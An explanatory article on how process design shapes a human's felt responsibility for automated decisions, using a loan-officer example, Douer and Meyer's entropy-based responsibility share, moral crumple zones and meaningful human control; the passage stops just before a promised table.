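# How process design changes people's experienced responsibility for automated decisions

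## What it means to feel responsible for an automated decision

Experienced responsibility, also called felt responsibility, is the degree to which a person feels answerable for an outcome. The idea comes from research on job design in the 1970s, when psychologists studied why some jobs motivate people and others do not. It matters for automation because many organisations now split a decision between a system, which does most of the analysis, and a person, who approves or overrules the result. The design of this process affects how responsible the person feels, and that feeling may not match what they can actually influence.

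Suppose a bank's scoring system reads each loan application, estimates the risk of default and prepares a letter. A loan officer opens the file, looks at the recommendation and signs. She has four minutes per file and almost always agrees with the system. One day she signs a refusal for a woman whose income the system had misread, and the woman loses the house she was about to buy. Whether the officer is responsible depends on which of seven meanings of "responsible" we use.

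| Kind of responsibility | Meaning | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The share of the outcome that her own contribution determined | Would the same refusal have gone out with anyone else at the desk? |
| Role | The tasks and duties that come with her position | Checking the income documents before she signs |
| Moral | Whether she deserves praise or blame | Depends on what she could do and what she knew |
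| Legal | Liability to pay compensation, obey an order or face punishment | May fall on the bank and not on her |
| Accountability | The obligation to explain and justify the decision to someone who can impose consequences | Her answer to the bank's auditor |
| Attributed | The responsibility that observers assign to her | The applicant sees her name under the letter |
| Experienced | The degree to which she feels the outcome is hers to answer for | Her reaction when she hears about the house |

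The causal, role, moral and legal senses of responsibility go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapted them to automated systems. Its test for causal responsibility is a threshold, which an actor meets if their contribution was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The officer meets it because no letter leaves the bank without a signature, and would meet it whether they spent an hour on the file or never opened it. A designer who wants to compare those two cases needs a measure of degree, so the table defines causal responsibility as a share.

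Porter and colleagues propose four criteria for duties that come with a role. The duty should be clear, suit its context, be achievable with the actor's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the actor's other duties. Checking income documents is a clear duty, but it fails the last two criteria if the bank also expects the employee to process fifteen files an hour.

Legal liability can exist without causation. Porter and colleagues treat causal responsibility as a precondition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), an analysis of responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows for vicarious responsibility, in which one party answers for harm it did not contribute to.

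Felt responsibility is not one of Hart's senses. Porter and colleagues mention that people of a responsible character feel keenly what they owe to others, but leave this out of their four senses. Researchers can't deduce the feeling from the other rows of the table, so they have to ask the officer. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) took this approach with its own loan case, in which participants imagined approving applications alongside either an AI system or a colleague, then rated their own responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100.

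### The job characteristics model

Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, introduced experienced responsibility as one of three psychological states that make people want to do a job well. The other two are finding the work meaningful and knowing how well one is doing. In their job characteristics model, features of the job produce these states, which in turn produce motivation, satisfaction and good work. A job feels meaningful when it uses a variety of skills, involves completing a whole piece of work and affects other people's lives. Feedback lets workers know how well they are doing. Autonomy, meaning discretion over when and how to do the work, produces experienced responsibility. The more autonomy a job has, the more its results depend on the worker's own decisions rather than on the boss's instructions or a manual, so the worker has more reason to regard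 success and failure as personal.

They combined the five features, each scored from 1 to 7, into one figure:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

Autonomy multiplies the other parts of the score, so a job with hardly any of it scores low however well it does on the rest. Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, described a job similar to the loan desk, processing cheques in the back room of a bank. It scored 30, against an average of about 125 and a maximum of 343. The clerks had little say in how they worked and learned little about how well they did, although they handled other people's money and mistakes could matter a good deal.

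The same survey contains six statements on experienced responsibility. Employees marked their agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 7 (agree strongly), and the score is the average. Four statements concern the employee personally:

- "I feel a very high degree of personal responsibility for the work I do."
- "I feel I should personally take the credit or blame for the results."
- "Whether or not this job gets done right is clearly my responsibility."
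- "It's hard, on this job, for me to care very much" whether the work comes out right. (Agreement lowers the score.)

The remaining two are about colleagues in the same job, on the theory that people reveal their own feelings when they describe those of others:

- "Most people on this job feel a great deal of personal responsibility" for their own work.
- Most people on this job feel that getting it done right "is clearly their own responsibility".

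The statement about credit or blame comes close to moral responsibility, and the one about caring comes close to motivation, so the scale covers more than one feeling. It also assumes that the work is the employee's own. Kiggundu (1983), in *Task Interdependence and Job Design*, later separated responsibility for one's own work from responsibility for the work of people who depend on it. The loan officer is in the reverse of that second position, because she depends on work a machine has already done.

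Hackman and Oldham tested the model on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations and found that the link between autonomy and experienced responsibility was the weak part of the model. Autonomy alone accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in felt responsibility. Adding the other four job features raised this to 33 per cent, and autonomy then had the smallest weight of the five. Taken one at a time, all five features correlated with felt responsibility about equally, between .34 and .37 (1 is a perfect correlation). Hackman and Oldham suspected that autonomy was partly a proxy for a job's general complexity. The correlation between autonomy and felt responsibility also varied with employees' desire for personal growth at work. It was .59 among those with the strongest desire and .11 among those with the weakest.

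These survey correlations cannot show that changing the job would change how responsible people feel, but they do suggest that discretion is only one factor to examine. An officer who handles a case from start to finish and later learns what happened to the applicant may feel more responsible, even without more discretion.

### Control, knowledge and the sense of agency

Whether the officer ought to feel responsible is a question for moral philosophy, where most accounts require both control and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient, though a minority of philosophers treat knowledge as part of control. In the same encyclopedia, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) divides control into a causal connection with the outcome and a free choice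 to act. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone responsible for it. In an example from the encyclopedia's general entry, *Moral Responsibility*, a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it but may still be blameless.

Responsibility requires several kinds of knowledge, and the loan officer could lack any of them. She has to know what she is doing (turning down a sound applicant, as opposed to clearing a queue), why it is wrong and what may follow. Some philosophers add that she must believe she had an alternative, such as sending the file back. Opaque systems make such knowledge hard to get. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites American judges who relied on risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

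Philosophers also disagree about whether the awareness must be conscious at the moment of acting. If it must, an officer who signs without thinking has an excuse, and she could keep that excuse by deliberately never thinking about applicants. Critics find this implausible and hold that knowledge can be enough even when the person isn't thinking about it at the time. On the usual view, ignorance also doesn't fully excuse someone who is at fault for it, such as an officer who skipped the training on the system's known errors.

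The sense of agency is the experience of causing and controlling one's actions and their effects. In *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, Limerick, Coyle and Moore (2014) distinguish a feeling of agency, which precedes any reflection, from a judgement of agency, the explicit conclusion that "I did that". Researchers measure the judgement with ratings and try to measure the feeling indirectly, for instance through intentional binding, the shortening of the perceived interval between a voluntary action and its effect.

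People's sense of agency depends on cues that can mislead them, such as signals from their own movements and the match between what they expected and what happened. In one experiment that Limerick and colleagues review, participants steered a cursor with a joystick. Once the cursor strayed more than 50 degrees from their own movement, they attributed its movement to someone else. In another, participants felt that they had produced an event they had not, because it matched their prediction. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026), in *Rethinking personhood and agency*, report a similar effect with AI. The more a system seems to be an agent, the more people's sense of agency tends to fall, even where their objective control stays the same.

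A loan officer may still feel fully in control of her click without feeling responsible for the refusal. Binding experiments on agency typically deal with intervals of less than a second, while a bad loan decision can take months to show. It therefore helps to ask about each element of responsibility separately. *Don't blame me* (2026) used different items for moral responsibility, causality and knowledge, which were rated by people overseeing an automated system.

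### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Sometimes nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how responsibility for machines is ordinarily assigned. An operator who follows the manual is responsible for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This doesn't work for a machine that keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent this. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases where no one had enough control over the machine's behaviour to be justly held responsible for it.

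Matthias rejected the obvious remedy of having a human expert verify every result. In a footnote about a cancer-diagnosis system intended for places without a senior pathologist, he argued that nobody would need the system if every machine could have its own expert. Organisations have still put people at the end of automated processes. Wagner calls a process "quasi-automation" when the person only rubber-stamps the result, and examines self-driving cars, border searches based on passenger records and content moderation on social media. Legal rules for purely automated decisions do not apply once a person has approved the result, however little that person did.

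A person who formally approves an automated decision may take the blame when it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technological system instead of the driver, at the expense of the nearest operator. Elish's main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted, and newspapers attributed the accident to human error.

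Elish does not deny that the operators, who knew very little about what was happening, made things worse. She objects that the headlines left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks with a troublesome pipe, and the regulators who had neglected valve maintenance. She found a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, and raised the same concern about the safety driver of the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

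Responsibility gaps, where nobody can fairly be blamed, and moral crumple zones, where one person is blamed too much, both concern responsibility as other people assign it. A responsibility mismatch concerns the person's own feeling. It exists when someone feels clearly more or less responsible than their actual control warrants, even if no accident has occurred. For example, an officer might lie awake over refusals she had no means of catching, or dismiss ones she could have caught in a minute.

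### What a designer can change, and for what purpose

Meyer (2024) observes that algorithmic decision support depends on a series of human decisions, most of which nobody specifies, from the choice of where to use a system through its development and deployment. A process parameter is a feature of this kind that a designer can set on purpose. Such parameters fall into four groups:

- Manual parameters concern what the person does: the number of options the officer can choose from, and the time she has for each file.
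- Technical parameters concern the connection between person and system: whether she types or speaks her instructions, and whether the system presents itself as a tool or under a human name.
- Algorithmic parameters concern the calculation: how often the score is right, and how high the risk must be before the system recommends refusal.
- Organisational parameters concern the surroundings: what the job description requires her to check, and whether she has to defend her decisions to a reviewer.

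Even a small change in process design can affect how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me*, participants who could select only one action felt less responsible than those who had two. A designer who knows how to influence this feeling still has to decide what to aim for, and there are three defensible aims.

A process can be designed to raise people's sense of responsibility so that they stay vigilant. People tend to trust automated systems too much or too little, and too much trust can keep those who know better from objecting. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but did not object, because their captains assumed that the cruiser's sophisticated Aegis system had given its crew better information. People who feel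 responsible for the outcome have a reason to speak up. It is less certain how much the feeling increases vigilance. In Hackman and Oldham's data, it correlated at .65 with internal motivation, which the same questionnaire measured, but at only .16 with supervisors' ratings of the work.

Another aim is to match people's feeling of responsibility to their actual control. This is partly a matter of fairness, because people deserve guilt and blame only to the extent that they had control and knowledge. It is also practical, because an officer whose sense of responsibility follows her real influence knows which files are worth her attention. This aim can require a designer to lower the feeling as well as raise it. It fits most closely with meaningful human control, the standard under which a system responds to the relevant human reasons and its actions trace back to a person who understands their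 responsibility.

A designer may also want to relieve people of responsibility they cannot fulfil. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm when it falls into a hole. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, so nobody would hold the technician responsible, and society spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. If the bank can give its officer neither the time nor the information to catch a misread income, asking her to feel responsible distresses her without preventing any wrong refusals. The bank would then have to take her name off the letters and answer for them itself.

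## Working out how much the person can contribute

The bank in the loan example can't choose between these aims until it knows what its officer adds to a decision. Her job description and signature are poor guides because they stay the same however good the system becomes. The bank needs a written description of the process. It can then calculate her share of the outcomes from its own records.

### Describing the process

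Any decision that a person and a machine make together involves four steps: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, took these steps from earlier research on automation and used them to trace how information passes between the two. For each step, a designer should write down who acts, what the person knows that the system lacks, how long the person has and what they may change. The loan desk might look like this:

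| Step | Who acts | What the officer knows that the system lacks | Time | What she may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire the application and documents | System | Nothing | A few seconds | Nothing |
| Analyse the risk of default | System, then officer | What the income documents really show, if she opens them | Four minutes, shared with the next step | Her own view of the case, but not the score |
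| Select approval or refusal | Officer | Anything the applicant has explained by phone | What is left of the four minutes | The recommendation, in either direction |
| Send the letter | System | Nothing | Immediate | Nothing once she has signed |

If the officer has no information that the system lacks, she can contribute only by reasoning better from the same facts. Income documents in the file give her no extra information if she can't read them in the four minutes she has.

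*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a real process in similar detail, at a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor shows that one of the factory's 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and shows a full container as empty. If the operator presses the button then, the detergent ruins the milk. He has one piece of information that the sensor lacks, his memory of when he last filled the container. Operators estimate that they have a 90 per cent chance of judging a container's state correctly. An operator who doubts an alert can leave the control room for 15 minutes, climb a ladder and look inside.

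An unnecessary check costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 on average. But 99.975 per cent of alerts are correct. Even when the operator thinks there is milk left, the container is empty 99.8 per cent of the time, so checking costs about 748 shekels on average and pressing the button to flush it costs about 11. The best policy is to press the button every time, and an operator who does so contributes nothing to the choice.

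Most of the staff saw it differently. Douer and colleagues asked five of them about an imagined busy morning when the operator flushed a container that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier, losing 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the imagined operator bore little responsibility for the loss, but a shift supervisor, the quality manager and the finance chief held him fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal and liken the managers' verdict to a known bias in judging other people. Douer and Meyer explored that bias in the laboratory in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*.

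The shift supervisor's reason for his verdict, though, was that the operator could have called his supervisor back, and a supervisor who had just filled the container would have known it was very unlikely to be empty. The 90 per cent figure is an average across clear and vague memories. At the factory's own costs, a check is worth its cost once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13 per cent, and a phone call costs less than a trip up the ladder. A process description should therefore also list the people the operator can ask.

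### Calculating the person's share

Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain a colleague would be on average when guessing the loan officer's decision on the next file. If the officer approves half the files and the colleague has no other clue, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If the officer approves 99 files in 100, the colleague will nearly always guess right, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

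Now let the colleague see the system's recommendation before he guesses. Whatever uncertainty remains must come from the officer, since he already knows the system's part. Douer and Meyer define a person's causal responsibility as this remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty:

Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

X is the person's choice and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the entropy of the choice alone, H(X,Y) is the entropy of the choice and output as a pair, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once the output is known. Entropy is the sum of each possible result's probability times the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. The share ranges from 0, when the system's output fully determines the choice, to 1, when the two are unrelated.

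Anyone who copies the formula should check the last term, because *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) and the cheese factory paper both misprint H(Y) as H(X). For an officer who refuses one in ten of the files that the system flags and no others, the misprinted formula gives a share of 3.8, on a scale that ends at 1. The correct share is 0.77.

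Suppose that the bank's system recommends refusal in 40 per cent of cases, and that the officer departs from it in 10 per cent of cases on each side. The bank's log of 1,000 files would look like this:

| | Officer refuses | Officer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| System recommends approval | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The entropy of her choices, H(X), is 0.98 bits. The entropy of the system's recommendations, H(Y), is 0.97 bits, and the joint entropy, H(X,Y), calculated from the four cells in the middle of the table, is 1.44 bits. Once the recommendation is known, 1.44 − 0.97 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her choice remain, so her share is 0.47 / 0.98, or about 0.48. If she departs from each of the system's recommendations in only 2 per cent of cases, her share falls to about 0.15.

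The share measures how hard her decisions are to predict, not the proportion of files she decided. She changed the outcome of 100 files in 1,000, but her share is 0.48 because even a few such changes make her decisions much less predictable.

Her share also depends on which decisions she can change. If the bank shows her only the files that the system marks for refusal, and she still overturns a tenth of them, her share drops from 0.48 to about 0.20. The bank could work this out before changing the process by recalculating the table without the 60 refusals she could no longer make.

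### Predicted, measured and felt contribution

A log shows what people did, but Douer and Meyer use signal detection theory to predict people's share before a process exists. The theory describes how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart when the evidence overlaps. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two kinds, in standard deviations. A judge with a sensitivity of 0 can only guess. In Douer and Meyer's experiments, a system with a sensitivity of 1 was right 69 per cent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 was right 87 per cent.

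In a test of the predictions, 60 students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed the system's verdict. Participants gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the participants saw lengths that overlapped a lot, which gave them a sensitivity of 1, and the other half had a sensitivity of 2.3. Everyone worked through 100 items with a weak system and 100 with an accurate one, and the first 50 with each system were mainly for practice.

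Afterwards, they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7. The table compares these ratings with the share a perfectly rational person would have had and the share participants actually had.

| Person's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
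| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were roughly right except where poor judges worked with the accurate system. These participants should have left nearly everything to the system but overrated their own ability. Their decisions had a sensitivity of 2.0, lower than the system's own 2.3, so much of what they contributed was error and they would have done better by copying the coloured square.

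Participants' sense of how much they contributed followed their measured share fairly closely, falling when the system was better and rising when the person was. Each rating averaged agreement with three statements: that the participant had used the system's indications, had relied on them more than on their own ability, and could have done about as well without them. Agreement with the first two lowered the score. The ratings cover only part of experienced responsibility, because they don't measure whether participants would take the blame for a bad batch.

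Another statement did use the word "responsible", but it was about humans in general working with the same system. Agreement averaged 5.9 for the weak system, and for the accurate system it averaged 5.0 among good judges and 4.3 among poor ones. All of these are higher than the corresponding ratings participants gave themselves. The difference may be due to the word "responsible" or to rating someone else, and the experiment can't separate the two.

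Douer and Meyer also examined how the feeling arose. If people judge their contribution by watching what they do, the measured share should account for most of the effect of the experimental conditions on the ratings. It accounted for only about 32 per cent. When Douer and Meyer added participants' opinions of the system's ability and of their own, the opinion of the system was the most important link between the conditions and the ratings. The analysis is limited because the same questionnaire measured both the opinions and the felt contribution, and nobody varied the opinions independently. Still, it suggests that a loan officer could feel less involved after hearing how accurate the system is, even if she decides exactly as before. Douer and Meyer suggest regularly showing people the system's accuracy, their own accuracy and their share.

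The share also depends on the threshold the designer chooses, meaning how strong the evidence must be before the system flags a case. In a second experiment, 30 students with a sensitivity of 1 used two systems that both had a sensitivity of 2.3. One had a threshold that suited the participants' gains and losses. The other flagged items on very slight evidence, so it caught 99.6 per cent of defects but also flagged 65 per cent of intact items. As a result, its red square was right only about half the time.

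| System's threshold | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the person's | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Flags far more readily | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

So a bank can greatly increase its officer's share by making the system more cautious, without making it any worse at telling good borrowers from bad. She then has to sort the good applicants from the bad among many flagged files. She would do better to leave the unflagged files alone, because in the experiment a green square from the cautious system was right 99 per cent of the time. Participants second-guessed it much more often than they should have.

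Participants in both experiments got a result within seconds of every decision. A loan officer may wait months to learn that a borrower has defaulted, and she never learns whether someone she refused would have repaid. She probably couldn't judge her own contribution as well as the students did.

### Testing the measure

Suppose the officer ignores the system and tosses a coin for each applicant. Seeing the recommendation doesn't help anyone predict what she will do, so her share is 1, the maximum. An officer who does the opposite of every recommendation has a share of 0, because her choices can be predicted perfectly from the recommendations, even though she has reversed every outcome. If an officer approves everyone, both entropies are zero, so the share is undefined.

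Good judgement can even lower a person's share. An inspector who is as accurate as the better system in the experiment but never looks at it has a share of about 0.78. This is lower than the coin-tosser's because she and the system are both accurate and so often give the same answer. The share therefore measures how independent a person's choices are of the system's output, regardless of their quality. The formula also counts all the remaining uncertainty as the person's contribution, including accidental clicks.

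The predicted share helps guard against this. Douer and Meyer calculate it for a rational person who knows how accurate the system is, so a measured share far above the prediction is a reason to look for errors. A designer should never make a high share a target by itself, and should report the share alongside the accuracy of the final decisions.

The 2018 model also doesn't account for how the process presents the system's role. The predicted share is the same whether an action goes ahead only once the person approves it or goes ahead unless the person stops it, because the same information flows in both cases. But Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, found in an experiment with 400 participants that people tended to contribute less when they supervised a system that made the decisions than when the system only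 advised them. Saad and Meyer had to adapt the model to allow for this.

The model also assumes that the person's ability stays constant. An officer who is alert at nine in the morning and exhausted at five contributes a different share at each time, which a monthly figure doesn't show. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2023) modelled decisions in which abilities change over time. They use the term "Responsibility Cliff" because a person's causal responsibility is sensitive to a loss of ability through fatigue. A bank with enough data could calculate the share separately for files handled early and late in the day.

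### Judging a single decision

In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion through one employee's unauthorised trades. An inquiry found that the bank had failed to act on an earlier warning from its own risk systems, and the chief executive and the heads of the equities business resigned. Whether they deserved to lose their jobs depends partly on how often such warnings were false. An average share of responsibility can't answer this question, because entropy can't be calculated for a single event.

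In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) use this case to introduce two measures for single events. One measures the person's share in forming the information behind the decision by comparing three estimates of the situation: one from the system's information alone, one from the person's alone and one that combines them correctly.

Share in the information = distance from combined to system's estimate / (distance from combined to system's estimate + distance from combined to person's estimate)

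The distance is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The share is 0 if the combined estimate equals the system's, since the person added nothing, and 1 if it equals the person's.

The other measure scores how reasonable the action was. It takes the expected values of the chosen action and the best available action, given everything the person knew, and divides e raised to the first by e raised to the second, so the best action scores 1.

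In the worked example, one event in five is a real problem, and an alarm system is somewhat better than the person at recognising one. The alarm sounds, which by itself would put the chance of a problem at 72 per cent. But the person has seen strong signs that the event is harmless, which alone would put the chance at 1 per cent. Together, the two give a chance of 8 per cent. Responding to the alarm has an expected value of −8.4 points and ignoring it 7.6, so the person ignores it. The alarm turns out to be right, and the person loses 20 points.

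The combined estimate lies much closer to the person's than to the system's, so the person's share in the information is 79 per cent. The decision to ignore the alarm still scores 1 for reasonableness. The person acted correctly on the information but was unlucky. An investigator who looked only at the outcome would see someone who had overruled a correct alarm.

The reasonableness score depends on the units. An action worth one euro less than the best one scores 0.37, but if the bank counts in cents, the same action scores practically 0, so investigators should also report the difference in expected value. Both measures are also limited in principle, because they start from what the person knew at the time. The loan officer who never opened the income documents may score 1 for reasonableness, since refusal was sensible given the little she had seen. To judge whether she should have opened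 them, investigators need the process description and its time limits.

Other researchers approach single events through causation. In one model that Douer and Meyer discuss, a person's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for the person's action to decide the outcome. For the loan officer, whose signature every letter needs, N is always 0 and the score is always 1, so the model is no more informative than Porter and colleagues' threshold test. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) object that existing causal methods place too much blame on whoever contributed most to an outcome. They propose a framework that uses structural causal models, which explicitly represent how each factor affects the others.

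### When the system is far more accurate

In Douer and Meyer's model, the person's share of the contribution falls steadily as the system improves. When the system's goals match the person's, that share drops below 20 per cent once the system is more than twice as sensitive as the person, and is close to zero once it is three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the person's share is about 40 to 60 per cent if both are good and 60 to 80 per cent if both are poor, because the person has little reason to defer to a poor system.

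A designer could restore the person's share by installing a worse system, but the first experiment shows that this can make decisions worse. Among the poor judges, those using the weak system felt that they contributed more (4.3 against 2.5), but the sensitivity of their decisions was lower (1.1 against 2.0). A bank that did this would be refusing sound applicants to keep its officer involved.

Keeping the accurate system and adding a person to review its output may not help either. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) measured how much of the useful information in a task was reflected in AI predictions and in human decisions. The AI's predictions reflected about 65 per cent of it, and the decisions people made without the AI reflected about 15 per cent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions reflected only about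 30 per cent, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

One possible reason is that people count the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analysed this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They define the value of information as the amount by which it could reduce expected losses if someone used it perfectly. The potential gain from the AI is the value of the person's and the AI's information together, minus the value of the person's information alone. The actual gain is this amount minus a penalty for the person's imperfect use of the AI's advice. If the penalty is larger than the potential gain, the advice makes decisions worse.

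Whether the AI's advice helps depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. Suppose a loan officer reads the same credit report as the system and forms a poor opinion of the applicant. If the system also rates the applicant poorly, she becomes more confident, even though both judgments come from the same report. With little overlap, even a weak system helps people. With moderate overlap, a weak system makes their decisions worse, and the bank should withhold the system's advice until the system improves. With high overlap, advice never helps, and the best arrangement switches directly from the person deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. In all three cases, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better.

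This result is theoretical and covers only the quality of decisions. A bank may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as the European Union's restrictions on purely automated decisions. Douer and Meyer warn that people added only to satisfy such rules will contribute very little, and may lose motivation or interfere too much. Participants with poor judgement did interfere too much in their experiments, though nobody has shown that they did so because they felt powerless.

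Reversing Amin and colleagues' subtraction gives what the officer can add, which is the value of both sources together minus the value of the system's information alone. If she only reviews the same information the system uses, the difference is close to zero, and more time or a stricter job description won't increase it much. The bank could instead have her call applicants whose stated income doesn't match their documents, because she would learn things that aren't in the system's information.

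## Turning the conditions of meaningful human control into requirements

A loan officer can add information to the system's recommendation by phoning applicants, but she may lack the time to call or the power to act on what she hears. The theory of meaningful human control tries to set out what must be true before it is fair to hold a person responsible for what an automated process does. Philosophers have stated the theory as two conditions, and engineers have stated it as four properties that a bank can turn into features and tests.

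### From autonomous weapons to tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks. Campaigners wanted more than a human presence. If a soldier presses a button whenever a light comes on, no attack happens without him, but he knows too little to judge whether the attack is right.

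Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed a theory of what the slogan "meaningful human control" requires. They started from the view of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that people are responsible for an action if the mental process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia can fail the first requirement, because they may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street but be unable to. Someone who has been brainwashed fails the second, because the reasons they respond to are another person's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both requirements to processes made up of people and machines.

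Their tracking condition is that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so its behaviour would change to match if the relevant facts or reasons were different. One of their examples of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well but was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A lending system with a good record can have a similar fault. The bank's reason for refusing people is that they are unlikely to repay, but if the software misreads one type of payslip, it will recommend refusing applicants to whom that reason doesn't apply. A single error doesn't prove that tracking has failed, since designers have to decide how reliable the response needs to be for the system's purpose.

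The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, so the condition fails. The same could happen at the bank if the developers knew about the payslips and assumed that officers would catch the errors, while the officers assumed there were no errors.

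Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders do not perceive its actions as their own, however strict their legal duty. On this view, experienced responsibility is partly a condition of control as well as a result of how the process works. The formal definition requires only that someone is in a position to understand their responsibility, so an officer could meet it by understanding that she answers for a refusal, even if she does not feel responsible for it.

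Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and gets the result he wants, has meaningful human control over the weapon. A bank that deliberately sets its system to reject people unfairly also has meaningful human control over that system.

### Four properties, with tests for a loan desk

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), a group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, used structured brainstorming to derive four properties from the two conditions that engineers could work with. They consider each property necessary but do not consider the four together sufficient.

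A moral operating domain is a written account of the situations in which the system should work. Makers of automated cars already list the roads and weather their cars can handle. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do, which may be narrower than what it can do. The loan system can calculate a score from an unconfirmed income figure, but the bank may decide that the system ought not to recommend refusal on that basis. People affected by a system often disagree about its limits, so designers should ask them. In a hiring system that scores video interviews, for example, employers may want to process more applicants, while applicants want a say in how they present themselves. Some boundaries will stay unclear however carefully designers draw them, and in those cases people need to be able to decide when to depart from them.

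A person and a system have shared representations when their representations of the task, the situation and each other's abilities are compatible. A mismatch can be dangerous, as when a driver thinks the car is steering but the car is set up to leave the steering to the driver. On the loan desk, a mismatch could be as small as two definitions of "income". If the system uses the latest payslip and the officer has the yearly average in mind, their assessments of a seasonal worker may differ without her ever finding out why.

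The third property is that people have the ability and authority to control the system. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. (One sentence in their practical advice reverses the first half of this rule, apparently by mistake.) A manager who has the final say on hiring but only signs off the system's recommendations has authority without ability. The loan officer is in a similar position if she is allowed to reverse any recommendation but can't read the documents in four minutes. The bank can then raise her ability by giving her more time, or limit her responsibility to what she can check.

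The last property links what the system does to people who are aware of their moral responsibility. Anyone who makes a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. An investigator should also be able to trace any outcome to the human decisions behind it. For a refused loan, these include the choice of a risk threshold, which someone may have made two years before the officer signed the refusal.

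The table below applies the four properties to the loan desk. The figures in the tests are examples.

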